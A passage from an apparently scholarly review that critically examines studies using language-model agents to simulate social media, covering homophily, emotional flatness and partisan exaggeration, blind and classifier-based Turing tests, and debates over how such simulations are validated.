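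Real Voat users did sort themselves into groups. Mekacher and Papasavva grouped users by the forum where they were most active and calculated the E–I index, which is negative when most interactions stay within a group. It averaged −0.61 for v/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking overweight people, and 0.50 for v/politics, where users from many forums interacted.

Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues measured a separation more relevant to v/technology, between users who had arrived since the latest major Reddit ban and those who were there before it. They studied six general-interest Voat forums, including that one. By August 2018 the index was −0.66, meaning that 83% of reply ties stayed within one of the two groups. Newcomers made up 60% to 80% of active users in most periods, so random mixing would have kept only about 52% to 68% of ties within groups.

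Researchers could try to reproduce this separation in a simulation by comparing the agents present at the start with those that arrive later. The agents would first need to be able to choose whom they answer. For example, the simulator could show them several posts and let them reply to one or none.

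## Simulated political arguments compared with real ones

The agents on the simulated Voat forum had fixed levels of hostility and no memory of earlier quarrels, so they could hardly have argued as people do. A later study, *Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs* (Qiang, 2025), compared simulated and real political arguments more directly. It found that replies written by DeepSeek-Chat, a Chinese language model, differed from Reddit discussions in structure and tone.

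### Reddit threads and separate chains

Qiang collected posts and comments from r/worldnews, Reddit's international news forum, and linked each user to the people they had answered. The graph had about 9,000 users and over 13,000 links. Automatic classifiers labelled each comment as positive, neutral or negative. For the simulated graph, DeepSeek wrote 100 reply chains in which B answers A, C answers B and D answers C.

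On Reddit, some users posted repeatedly, pairs of users replied back and forth, and the tone often shifted from one reply to the next. In DeepSeek's chains, no user appeared twice, and most replies kept the tone of the opening message.

The difference in structure follows entirely from the design. One hundred chains of four new users make 400 users and 300 links, whatever the model writes. If Qiang had cut 100 four-message chains out of the Reddit data and given every message a new author, the graph would have been the same, with no clusters and no returned replies. The Reddit graph's density is partly a visual impression from the plot. By the usual definition, the share of possible links that exist, DeepSeek's graph is about 12 times as dense because it is so small.

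The difference in tone is harder to judge. Qiang's prompts told the model which emotion to express, so a steady tone may only mean that it followed instructions. Qiang also gives no figures for how often the tone changed in either graph. Qiang removed common words from the Reddit data, apparently before labelling, which could have exaggerated the changes there. The standard list of words to remove includes "not" and "no", so "not a good idea" would become "good idea". If a classifier mislabels one message in five as the opposite sentiment, 59% of four-message chains with a constant tone will seem to change.

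In another trial, DeepSeek was instructed to write neutral replies to a simulated user's neutral message, but a classifier labelled 26 of the 31 replies positive. Nearly all the replies in the next round were positive too. This is better evidence of a default towards friendliness, though it comes from one starting message and the classifier may have counted ordinary politeness as positive.

Qiang proposes letting users reappear in several chains and giving them a memory. A fair test would also give the model the opening messages of real Reddit chains and compare its continuations with what people wrote.

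### Agents calibrated on an Italian election

In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) used the simulator Y Social and took agents' politics, activity and toxicity from Twitter data on the 2022 Italian election. Each run had 100 agents divided among four political coalitions and lasted 21 simulated days. The researchers varied the language model, the feed and the starting network, in which agents followed either nobody or everybody, and ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

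Composta and colleagues report that the agents formed a realistic network structure, but that their messages varied less in tone and toxicity than people's. The evidence for realistic structure comes mainly from replies. For each coalition, the researchers calculated the share of replies that went to members of the same coalition, and correlated the four simulated shares with the four real ones. The median correlation was 0.85 for the smaller model with the standard feed.

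A correlation based on four numbers has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, and about 91% of the runs fell short. The correlation also ignores how strong the homophily is. If coalitions make up 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% of the agents and everyone replies at random, the shares of replies that stay within each coalition will be the same four numbers. If the shares among real users are 90%, 70%, 70% and 60%, the correlation is 0.99, although the agents have no political preference and the real users have a strong one. Since the researchers copied the coalitions' sizes from the real data, some of the match may be baseline homophily.

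The simulations did worse on toxicity. Among real users, hostility towards members of one's own coalition was spread evenly across the coalitions, but in an example simulation it was concentrated in two. Only 2% to 3% of the correlations for toxicity were significant, no more than expected by chance. This was despite the prompt for every post and comment specifying a level of toxicity, and the models lacking the usual restrictions.

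Changing the model, feed or starting network made little difference. Composta and colleagues conclude that agents need more careful psychological modelling from the start. The persona and the coalition's principles, which stayed in the prompt throughout, may have outweighed everything else. But correlations based on four numbers vary so much between runs that a real effect of the settings could also have gone undetected.

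Agents' opinions also drifted towards neutral, which could be mistaken for the effect of discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested six models and found that agents changed position about as often when they could not see one another's contributions as when they could. Reminding agents of their starting positions greatly reduced the changes. The Italian simulations did not include a group of agents that updated their opinions without reading anyone else's contributions.

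### Who reposts a hateful post

Some simulations predict who will spread hostility without generating hostile text. Huang (2026), in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, studied four cascades (a cascade is a post and all its reposts) on Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter. Three of the posts were hateful and targeted transgender people, Muslims and diversity programmes, and the fourth was a harmless post about entertainment. Each had between 2,267 and 3,980 reposters. GPT-4o-mini labelled the reposters' communities, their stance on the subject and how much they had engaged with hateful content.

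Between 97.4% and 99.7% of the people who reposted the hateful posts were hostile to the group concerned. Most appeared to have reposted directly from the original, and the longest chains had four to six steps, compared with 40 for the harmless post. Part of this contrast comes from Huang's assumption that each person reposted from the most recent earlier reposter they followed, or from the original if they followed none. Reposters of the hateful posts seldom followed one another, so this rule linked most of them directly to the original.

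In the simulation, each agent represented one real reposter. GPT-4o-mini received that person's labels, the text of the post and how many of the accounts they followed had already reposted it. The model estimated the probability of a repost, and the program then used that probability to decide at random whether the agent reposted. Huang had first asked the model to play the user, but it often refused, and hateful posts spread far less than the harmless one.

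In the simulated cascades of hateful posts, 98% to 100% of reposters were hostile, while in the harmless cascade none were. Huang regards this as the simulator's main success, but picking agents at random from each cascade would have given almost the same percentages. The agents represented people who had reposted the post in reality, and nearly all of those people were hostile in the hateful cascades, while none were labelled hostile in the harmless one. Simple rules that ignored the post's text came slightly closer to the real share of hostile reposters than the LLM agents did. A better test would include people who saw the post and did not repost it.

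The prompt also told the model that hostile users with a history of engaging with toxic content repost inflammatory material with a probability of 0.7 to 0.95, and that sympathetic users do so with a probability of 0.2 to 0.5.

The simulator could not reproduce the size of the hateful cascades. Even if every agent reposted as soon as someone it followed did, the simulation would reach only 8% to 24% of the real reposters, compared with 87% for the harmless post. Huang infers that hateful posts spread largely through Bluesky's feeds, which the simulation left out.

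Huang also compared homophily in reposting with homophily in following. Each figure below is the share of repost links that connect users with similar records of toxic engagement, minus the same share for follow links. A positive value means reposts connected similar users more often than follows did.

| Subject of the post | Bluesky | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | −0.011 | −0.026 |
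| Muslims | +0.056 | +0.041 |
| Diversity programmes | +0.102 | −0.106 |
| Entertainment | −0.097 | −0.100 |

For diversity programmes, the simulated figure is negative and the Bluesky figure is positive, but the Bluesky figure comes from only 19 labelled links and its true value could easily be negative. The Bluesky figure for transgender people is also too uncertain to establish its sign. The post about Muslims is the only hateful one with a clear pattern on Bluesky, and the simulation matched it.

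Huang removed parts of the simulation one at a time and ranked them by how much the results changed. The ranking measures distance from the full simulation, not from Bluesky, so a large change does not necessarily mean a loss of realism. Leaving out the post's text reduced the average error on the three hateful cascades from 0.079 to 0.013. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the open model Qwen3.5-9B corrected the sign for diversity programmes but made the sign for transgender people wrong.

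Three other hateful posts were more openly hostile and spread differently. Only 0.9% to 20.4% of their reposters were hostile, and more than half of those who reposted the most violent one supported the group it attacked. Many people seem to have reposted them in order to condemn them. The prompt's guidance that sympathetic users repost less often would probably mislead the simulator here.

### Replies that overstate a user's politics

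Composta's agents varied too little, but other agents have been more partisan than the people they imitated. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, selected 1,186 X users from 21 million interactions about the 2024 US presidential election. They had six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families answer the same tweets these users had answered. The models received either only a score for the user's political leaning or the user's name, biography and 30 of their tweets.

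When given only the score, most models wrote a mixture of partisan and neutral replies whatever the user's politics. When given the tweets, their replies were far more partisan. DeepSeek's replies for Republican users were pro-Republican about 45% of the time with the score and 95% with the tweets. For users classed as neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

The 95% figure is probably too high, because users could be classed as Republican even if most of their tweets were neutral. Nudo and colleagues counted a pro-Republican tweet as +1, a pro-Democratic one as −1 and a neutral one as 0, and classed users with an average above 0.25 as Republican. Someone with 15 pro-Republican tweets and 35 neutral ones averages 0.30 and counts as a Republican, although 70% of their tweets are neutral. An agent that takes a Republican side in 95% of its replies exaggerates that person's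 partisanship.

The agents also used emojis and hashtags more often than people did. About 12.5% of human tweets contained an emoji and 3.7% a hashtag, while Mistral used them in over 49% of its replies. Rainbow emojis were nearly 20 times as common in DeepSeek's tweets as in people's, and the hashtag #MAGA was 10 to 15 times as common. The prompts limited replies to 100 characters, which may have encouraged slogans.

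About 5% of the human replies were toxic. The models wrote few toxic replies when they had only the score, but some, especially Google's, exceeded the human rate when they had the tweets. Nudo and colleagues also ranked each generated reply by toxicity against the 30 example tweets. If an agent wrote like its user, its replies should fall evenly across the ranks. Most models' replies fell in the upper half, and those of the smaller Google model were often more toxic than all 30 examples. People may be harsher when replying than when posting, so ranking the user's own reply the same way would show how much of this is exaggeration.

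Nudo and colleagues found that giving an agent more information about a user can make it less realistic. They tested single replies, so their results don't show whether agents escalate over several turns.

### When agents flatten and when they exaggerate

Whether an agent is too bland or too extreme depends partly on the prompt. When the prompt gives little detail, a model tends to write in its default style, which is usually polite and neutral. When the prompt contains strong statements or examples, the model tends to repeat them more often than a person would.

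*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* varied the amount of partisan material in its agents' personas step by step. The personas came from the American National Election Studies, in which respondents rate politicians and groups from 0 to 100. Anything a respondent rated 90 or above went on a list of things the agent loves, and anything rated 10 or below went on a list of things it hates. The agents then rated their own party and the opposing one, and the researchers compared the gap with the one in the respondents' own answers. Agents with full personas showed a larger gap than the respondents. Removing the two lists brought the gap to about the human level, and also removing party identity and past votes took it below that.

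In the simulated network, the same changes moved the agents from almost complete separation to a level of cross-party ties close to Twitter's. But no version matched every human benchmark, and adding non-political interests did not reduce polarisation. The researchers suggest that survey answers become too prominent in a persona. A respondent may not think about an opinion for weeks after giving it, but an agent reads it before every action.

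Exaggeration also depends on the task. Political labels alone led Chang and colleagues' models to sort friends almost entirely by party, but in Nudo and colleagues' study, a leaning score alone produced fairly neutral tweets. A short profile offers little except the label, whereas a model answering a tweet can respond to its content, and may do so without taking a side if it was trained to be agreeable.

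*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that when people use LLMs to write political replies, the models strengthen views within a group but soften exchanges between opponents. Simulated agents could therefore hold more extreme positions than people while expressing them more calmly.

Exaggeration can also reduce variety. Suppose five Republican users express their politics in 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of their replies, and the five agents based on them all do so in 95%. The agents are more partisan than the users on average (95% against 50%), and the differences between individuals have disappeared. A study needs to report both the average and the variation to detect both the exaggeration and the flattening.

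### An emotional state that lasts between encounters

One proposed remedy for flat emotion is to store each agent's emotional state outside the language model. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Sentipolis* to prevent what they call emotional amnesia, where agents argue, part and meet again as if nothing had happened. They give each agent three numbers between −1 and 1, for pleasure, arousal (how energised it is) and dominance (how much in control it feels).

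The numbers change in two ways. After each round of a conversation, the language model adjusts both speakers' values. When enough important events have accumulated, the agent also reflects on its memories and makes a further adjustment. In between, all three numbers fade towards zero according to

s(t + Δt) = s(t) × 2^(−Δt / T)

where s is the emotional state and T is its half-life, which Fu and colleagues set at two hours. A pleasure score of −0.8 after an insult therefore becomes −0.4 two hours later and about −0.01 after twelve. The agent also stores each memory with the emotion attached to it, so recalling an old insult can bring the anger back.

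The program finds the three points closest to the agent's three numbers among 264,705 speech recordings that people had labelled by emotion, and passes those labels to the model. The model turns the labels into a short description of how the agent feels, which goes into the prompt for its next conversation in place of the numbers. In one example, two shop workers complain about a possible candidate for mayor. One ends up happier than he began, and the other feels a mixture of contempt and surprise.

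Fu and colleagues simulated 25 agents with an emotional state for 12 hours and compared them with agents that lacked one. Three language models scored the conversations. The table gives the range of changes across the three judges.

| Model behind the agents | Emotional continuity | Believability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +110% to +316% | +35% to +85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −6% to +30% | +25% to +61% |
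| GPT-4o Mini | +68% to +189% | −26% to −7% |

Emotional continuity means that an agent's feelings stay coherent over time. GPT-4o Mini improved greatly on this but became less believable. Fu and colleagues suspect that smaller models treat a description of an emotion as an instruction to display it. This resembles the exaggeration that Nudo and colleagues found when they added a user's tweets.

Fu and colleagues tested which parts of their agents mattered by removing them one at a time. The agents ran on Kimi K2, a Chinese model. Continuity fell by 1.72 points out of 10 without the link between emotion and memory, and by 1.94 without the written description of the emotion. Believability fell by 1.22 without fading. Empathy was higher in every reduced version than in the full one.

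These results are weak evidence. The caption defines the differences as the full system's score minus the reduced system's, but treats negative numbers as favouring the full system, and these cannot both be right. One language model gave all the scores, and each comparison probably rests on only 17 or 18 of them, because the differences are all multiples of one eighteenth or, in one case, one seventeenth.

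The evaluation by people was more careful. Graduate-level linguists from three institutions scored some of the conversations using the same instructions as the model judges. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.87 for continuity, 0.81 for believability and 0.58 for empathy. When one of the model judges was included, alpha was 0.83 overall and 0.73 for believability. The overall figure pools different qualities, so some of the agreement may come from qualities that nearly everyone scores high or low. The linguists judged the conversations against a written standard and did not compare them with human conversations.

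Fu and colleagues also report that the agents' relationships were mutual and that stable groups formed. But both agents rated the relationship after every conversation, so a conversation would normally create a tie in each direction.

### Emotion-guided memory

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Introvert*, looked for the cause of flat emotion in how agents interpret social situations. They gave 200 people and 200 agents stories about small conflicts, such as being left out of a party by a close friend, and asked how angry they would be or whether they would want revenge. People's answers covered the whole five-point scale on many questions, while agents' answers clustered together. Agents' answers to different questions were also much more strongly correlated than people's. For example, the correlation between agents' willingness to threaten someone and their willingness to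 hurt them was 0.86.

In the proposed remedy, the agent picks out social cues, interprets them, sets a goal and then weighs possible responses before acting. It has a short-term memory for the current exchange and a long-term one for social norms and past behaviour. Zhang and colleagues call the memory emotion-guided, but they give no rule for how emotion determines what the agent recalls.

The researchers tested the agents on three Reddit events with 3,021 to 4,146 comments each. The F1 score for matching users' emotions rose from 0.613 with the original agents to 0.697 with the new ones, and the score for matching their stance rose from 0.626 to 0.745. The average gap between the simulated and real spread of attitudes fell only from 0.087 to 0.082, so most of the flattening of opinions remained. The researchers also assigned each agent a starting emotion, which may account for part of the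 match on emotion.

### Whether written-in emotion is evidence

An agent whose prompt describes it as angry will probably write angrily. If it does so again an hour later because the program has saved its anger, the program is working as intended, but this does not show that a person would have stayed angry that long. A judge who scores emotional continuity is therefore partly checking whether the model followed its prompt. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated their agents against human populations.

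Emotion that researchers write into agents can still be useful if it predicts something they did not also write in. Researchers could set the emotional half-life in Sentipolis from data on how long people stay upset, then test whether the agents return to old quarrels as often as Reddit users do, or whether individual speakers become more hostile at the human rate. But more persistent anger could make a simulation less realistic if agents have to answer every mention, as on the simulated Voat forum, and cannot leave a quarrel as people can.

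Marigliano, Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*, also wrote emotion into their agents, but checked the result against human behaviour. They gave 537 American and Canadian personas personality scores, then used a table of weights to convert the scores into tendencies towards eight emotions. They based the weights on earlier psychological studies rather than estimating them directly from data. Neuroticism, for instance, raised fear, sadness and anger. The agents then reacted to events including the US Supreme Court's reversal of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights.

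Marigliano and colleagues compared the agents' responses with Facebook users' reactions to news links. The agents reproduced several differences between age groups but expressed less anger than people did. The comparison may exaggerate that gap, since Facebook users can show anger with one click, and those who react probably feel more strongly than those who scroll past. Still, it tested the emotional model against outside data that could contradict it, and the researchers conclude that the agents need further calibration before they can stand in for people.

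## Blind tests by readers and classifiers, and what a match proves

Readers who know what they are judging tend to find what they expect. The Ljubljana researchers who read chains of Reddit messages by hand presumably knew the agents came from their own project, and they had no other chains for comparison. In a blind test, readers see generated and human text side by side without knowing which is which, and researchers compare the readers' accuracy with chance.

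### Reddit threads with the words replaced

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test on whole discussions in *The Collective Turing Test*. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether a person exchanging written messages with it can tell it from a human. The researchers took the first 20 comments under each of 16 Reddit posts on eight topics and had a language model rewrite each thread one comment at a time. For each comment, a fresh copy of the model received the post, the comments generated so far and an instruction to reply to a particular comment in about as many words as the Reddit user had written. Both versions of a thread had the same reply structure, usernames and profile pictures, so only the wording differed.

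The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both far behind the best models of 2026. Participants saw a post with the two conversations side by side, cut to the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments, and picked the one they thought was human. Each participant judged six pairs and never saw the same post twice. An extra pair, in which one commenter said it was an AI assistant, caught people who were not reading.

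Bouleimen and colleagues preregistered the study, publishing their predictions before collecting any answers so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They predicted that Llama's threads would be harder to spot than GPT-4o's and that longer threads would be easier to spot. A typing error in the registration reversed the Llama prediction, but the explanation next to it made the intended direction clear. A technical fault removed the two threads about films, which left 14 posts.

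The 203 participants who passed the checks made 1,205 judgements and were right 61% of the time. They picked the human thread in 66% of the pairs with GPT-4o and 56% of those with Llama. Length had no consistent effect. The table shows a typical participant's chance of being right, calculated from the coefficients of the study's regression, which uses the same length effect for both models.

| Comments shown | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
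|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 49% |
| 2 | 67% | 57% |
| 4 | 65% | 54% |
| 6 | 69% | 58% |
| 8 | 75% | 66% |
| 16 | 66% | 55% |

Only the difference between one comment and eight is statistically significant. Bouleimen and colleagues write that accuracy approaches chance at 16 comments, but the estimate for GPT-4o is still 66%.

They also point out that readers were fooled 39% of the time, above the 30% often taken as Turing's threshold. That threshold is low for this test, because readers who guessed every time would be fooled 50% of the time. If readers either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 22% of cases overall and 12% with Llama (0.12 + 0.88 / 2 = 0.56 correct).

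The sample is large enough to compare the two models. With about 600 judgements for each, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points, so readers spotted even Llama's threads slightly more often than chance. But the judgements cover only 14 posts, and the regression accounted for differences in skill between participants but not differences in difficulty between posts. Adding more readers would not show whether the result holds for other threads. Most of the 14 posts were on mild subjects such as feta cheese, Windows 12 and ice hockey, so they are a weak test of how well the models argue.

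Participants explained afterwards how they had recognised the AI conversations. Two researchers independently sorted the explanations from the 58 people who had been right at least 80% of the time. Agreement between the researchers was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 to 0.75 for the main categories, but this doesn't measure whether participants agreed about the threads. Style came up in 82.5% of the explanations. In the study's table, the most common complaint, at 49.1%, was that the AI comments were too formal or polished, although the running text reports that figure for tone. About a fifth said that the AI users lacked personality or agreed too much, even though the models were instructed not to express agreement.

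The 58 may not have been much better judges than the rest. Each participant saw six pairs, so being right at least 80% of the time meant getting five or six right. If every participant had the same 61% chance on each pair, about 51 of the 203 would have done that by luck.

Even so, the result would have counted against the models if participants had picked the human thread nearly every time. In the Ljubljana reading, nobody had decided in advance how many unrealistic chains would be too many, so no result could have counted against the models.

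### Classifiers that readers cannot match

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, used a classifier instead of human readers. They had nine open models answer real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit's r/politics in the style of particular users. They trained the classifier on equal numbers of human and generated replies and tested it on replies not used in training. An accuracy of 50% would mean the classifier could not tell them apart.

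When the models received a description of the user, which is how most simulations define their agents, accuracy never fell below 85%. Pagan and colleagues added further help step by step:

- The description of the user made almost no difference compared with a bare request for a reply, and sometimes made the text easier to detect.
- Ten examples of the user's own replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points.
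- Relevant earlier posts by the user lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.
- Fine-tuning the model on human replies helped some models and made others easier to detect.

The best combinations still left detection accuracy at 75% to 85% for the four models that were generally hardest to detect. Generating 20 replies and keeping the one that another classifier rated most human usually lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points.

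Some of the remaining clues were emotional. Toxicity was among the classifier's most useful features on all three platforms, and on X and Reddit it became more useful after the improvements. Model and human replies also still differed in their use of positive and negative emotion words. These features matter most in a study of escalation. Length may also have helped the classifier, because the models were told to write one sentence and the people had no such limit.

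Replies that were harder to detect also tended to be less like what the user had really written. On Bluesky, the typical cosine similarity with the real reply fell from 0.34 to 0.28 in the best combinations. Of the 20 candidates, the one closest to the real reply was also the most human-looking only 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick.

Münker and colleagues compared generated messages with real users' messages on X. They collected posts by members of the American and German parliaments from the first half of 2023, along with the public's replies, and used a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They either put examples of a user's messages in the model's prompt or fine-tuned the model on users' messages. The table gives results for replies. Word overlap is measured by BLEU, which is 0 if the generated and real replies share no wording and 1 if they are identical.

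| Replies on X | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| English: word overlap | 0.019 | 0.239 |
| English: correlation of emotions | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| German: word overlap | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| German: correlation of emotions | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Fine-tuning clearly did best in English. An overlap of 0.239 is surprisingly high for free conversation, and may mean that some of the very active users the researchers selected often repeat themselves. In German the improvement was small and the scores varied widely, probably because the model had far fewer replies to learn from (185,000 against 17.8 million) and because the tools that scored the emotions work better in English. Münker and colleagues recommend testing agents in the setting to be simulated and fine-tuning them instead of relying on prompts.

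This seems to contradict Pagan and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning had mixed effects. But they added it to prompts that already contained examples and earlier posts, and the models it helped most were instruction-tuned (trained to follow instructions), like the one Münker and colleagues used.

They also trained a program to predict whether a user would reply to a post. In English it was right 97% of the time, but the test contained equal numbers of posts that the user had answered and ignored, whereas real users ignore nearly all posts. If a user answers one post in a hundred, the program would correctly predict 97.4% of those replies, but it would also predict replies to 2.8% of the other posts. The simulated user would then reply to about 3.7% of posts, almost four times as often as the real user. A simulation using this program could therefore produce far too much conversation despite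 the program's 97% accuracy.

### How text can fool people but not programs

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, offer an explanation for why readers and classifiers differ. A judge can fail to tell two texts apart because they are alike, or because they differ in ways the judge does not use. To separate these cases, the researchers had people and OpenAI's GPT models answer questions about short stories involving deception or irony. They then showed more than 3,800 human judges pairs of answers, one from a person and one from a model.

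People became much worse at finding the machine's answer as the models improved. On a scale where 0 means guessing, they scored 1.36 with GPT-4 and 0.77 with GPT-5. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors separated the sources 98% of the time with GPT-4 and 93% with GPT-5, so most of the evidence was still in the text. People had relied on GPT-4's answers being longer, but GPT-5's were closer to human length. The remaining signs were mostly in punctuation and typing errors, to which people gave little weight.

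The wording of the question mattered as well. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to find the human answer instead of the machine's, the score with GPT-5 fell from 0.77 to 0.27. Bouleimen and colleagues asked participants to pick out the human conversation, so they might have done better if asked to find the AI one. Readers are also at a disadvantage to classifiers, which have learned from labelled examples.

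*The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap in simulated social networks. Even after agents were fine-tuned on Bluesky posts, a classifier recognised their threads about 95% of the time, although in earlier work by some of the same researchers, similar fine-tuning had left human judges almost unable to tell generated text from human text. A whole thread also gives a classifier more evidence than one reply. If it is right about 75% of single replies and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 11 replies will be right 97% of the time.

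In an experiment where people talk to agents, it may be enough that those people can't tell the agents' text from human writing. In a simulation, other language models read the text, and GPT-5 was much better than people at recognising its own model's answers, with a score of about 2.0. Agents could therefore respond to traces of machine writing that no human user would notice.

### Why convincing text says nothing about the network

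None of these tests measures who talks to whom, because no agent chose a friend or decided whether to continue an argument. In the Collective Turing Test, the researchers copied the reply structure from Reddit, so thread depth and returned replies were identical in the real and generated versions whatever the models wrote. Pagan et al. and Münker et al. tested single replies to messages that the researchers had picked.

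Randomly shuffling the usernames on a real forum's comments would leave every word human-written, so no reader or classifier could detect anything wrong with an individual comment, but returned replies would become rare and any homophily would disappear. Conversely, in Gu and colleagues' simulation of Bluesky, simple equations that produced no posts came closer to the real network's homophily than language models did.

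Tests of single messages also miss escalation. A classifier that scores comments one at a time will give the same result for a thread of realistic comments even if they are in the wrong order. A blind test could examine escalation by having readers compare whole arguments on contentious subjects, using real and generated threads that each developed in their own way.

### The dispute over validity

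*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), the published version of the review described earlier, reviews how 35 studies checked their simulations. Fifteen relied only on subjective judgements of whether the simulation was believable, and 22 used such judgements as their main check. Some used a language model as the judge. Only five studies set out to reproduce the structure of a network, and two studied emotion. One person classified all the studies, so the counts depend on that person's reading. The field is also much larger now than when the search was done in March 2025. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues found 4,200 Google Scholar results for "LLM social simulation" from the first three months of 2026.

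Larooij and Törnberg object more to checks that test the wrong thing than to subjective checks. They argue that realistic prose is little support for a simulation meant to show how a ranking algorithm affects users. They say researchers should test what agents share, whom they follow and how they respond to what they see. They also require evidence from human data and results from several runs.

Anthis and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They think simulations could make research with human subjects cheaper and easier to scale if researchers deal with problems such as bias and lack of variety. But they define a simulation as generating "accurate and verifiable data" that researchers can use as if it came from people, and hardly any of the social-network simulations described so far would meet that standard. The optimists and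 the sceptics therefore agree about much of the present evidence but disagree about whether the problems can be fixed.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that training makes language-model agents tend to behave like an average person, because models learn to predict likely text, which favours common opinions over rare ones. In a game where each player guesses a number and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins, GPT-4's most common guesses were the same as people's, but it chose the less common numbers far less often than people did.

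A simulation can match a forum's average rate of retaliation and still produce far fewer long arguments if its agents vary less than the real users do. In an invented forum, one user in ten answers an insult with an insult 90% of the time, and everyone else does so 2% of the time, for an average of 10.8%. After a first insult between two users picked at random, the chance of four retaliations in a row, two from each, is about 1 in 150, almost entirely because two quarrelsome users sometimes meet. In a simulation where every agent retaliates 10.8% of the time, the average is the same, but the chance is about 1 in 7,400.

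Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and found that 14 compared their results with human data. All 14 compared averages, but only nine compared the amount of variation, and most of these found less among the agents than among people. Wu and colleagues still see a use for simulations whose agents match people on average but vary too little. They say researchers should use them to claim only general patterns, such as that segregation occurs, and not exact quantities or the paths of individuals. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation was informative even though its households all had the same preferences. By this rule, a simulation with too little variety might show that agents with political personas form separate groups, but not what share of ties would cross party lines or how often a thread would turn into a long quarrel.

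Results from Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can restore some of the missing variety. They gave agents running on an unmodified Qwen model a range of personality descriptions and asked them three divisive survey questions. On two of the questions, every agent gave the same answer at the start of every simulation. They then fine-tuned 25 versions of the model on different groups of Bluesky users, and the share of agents who initially agreed fell to an average of 85%. They did not measure whether people disagree to the same extent.

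Uniform opinions can also look like homophily. In the runs with the unmodified model, 96% of connected agents agreed with each other, compared with 72% after fine-tuning. The unmodified model's agents agreed with their neighbours because they agreed with everyone, so the 96% is not evidence of an echo chamber.

### When a match misleads

A simulation can match human data because the language model was trained on that data. Larooij and Törnberg add that training data also includes research on homophily and polarisation, so a model may be reproducing a published finding when it seems to emerge from the simulation. Bouleimen and colleagues guarded against testing models on their own training data by choosing conversations from December 2023, after both models' training data ended. Those conversations may not be a safe test for newer models, which may have trained on them. Removing names and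 dates is not enough either, since Wu and colleagues cite evidence that models can identify the event a prompt describes.

A match may also come from the prompt. Bouleimen and colleagues, who revised their prompt once after a pilot study, told their models to include typing errors, leave out some full stops and rarely use emojis. This shows that models can imitate Reddit when told how, but not that agents would write this way by default. The prompt can also make a simulation less realistic. When Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues included an agent's own survey answers in its prompt, nearly every message was about the survey question, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 94% to 98%.

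Even a match that doesn't come from the prompt or from memory can have the wrong cause. Suppose 80% of ties on a real platform join people of the same party, and two simulations reproduce this figure. In the first, agents follow whomever the feed shows them, and the feed is partisan. In the second, agents prefer their own party whatever the feed contains. If researchers switch to a random feed and the parties are equal in size, the share will fall to 50% in the first simulation and stay at 80% in the second. The original match gives no reason to trust either prediction, yet people usually build such simulations to make predictions of this kind. Data from before and after a real change to a platform's feed would be a much better test.

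### Changing the model or the persona

If a result depends on which language model runs the agents, it probably reflects the model more than people. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues tested this in 595 simulations, varying seven settings that included the model, the number of agents and the starting network. The choice of model explained more of the variation in how detectable the threads were, and in how far opinions converged, than any other setting. Agreement fell in 83% of the runs with Minitaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments, but in 36% of the runs with Google's Gemma, where it rose slightly on average. Whether a researcher concluded that discussion divides people could therefore depend on which of these models they used.

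The effect of homophily was more stable. Starting the simulation with similar agents close together changed later assortativity in the same direction for every language model and population size. But the choice of language model explained only 9% of the variation in how opinions converged, and starting homophily explained only 9% of the variation in assortativity. Most of the differences between runs came from other settings, combinations of settings or chance.

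When agents in one network run on different models, the model can affect how many comments an agent receives. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* reports 214 simulations with up to four models at once. The simulations rotated personas from real Moltbook agents among the models to separate the effect of the persona from that of the model. Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their proportional share of comments. The same persona received 23% fewer comments per post on Mistral's Magistral than on gpt-oss.

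With two models in the network, differences between models explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post, and differences between personas explained 8.6%. With four models, the shares were 31.7% and 5.6%. The researchers suggest that the model's influence grows with the number of models, but part of the rise may be due to which models were included. The most and least popular models, gpt-oss and Magistral, appear together in only one of the ten possible pairs and three of the ten possible trios, but every four-model run included both.

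These simulations also show how popularity can look like homophily. Agents running on gpt-oss commented on one another 44% more than random mixing would produce, but agents running on the other models also favoured gpt-oss agents, and the average excess in comments on them across all five models was 39%. Magistral's agents commented on one another 15% less than expected by chance. A study that looked only at gpt-oss would have reported strong homophily, when the excess mostly reflected a popular style of writing.

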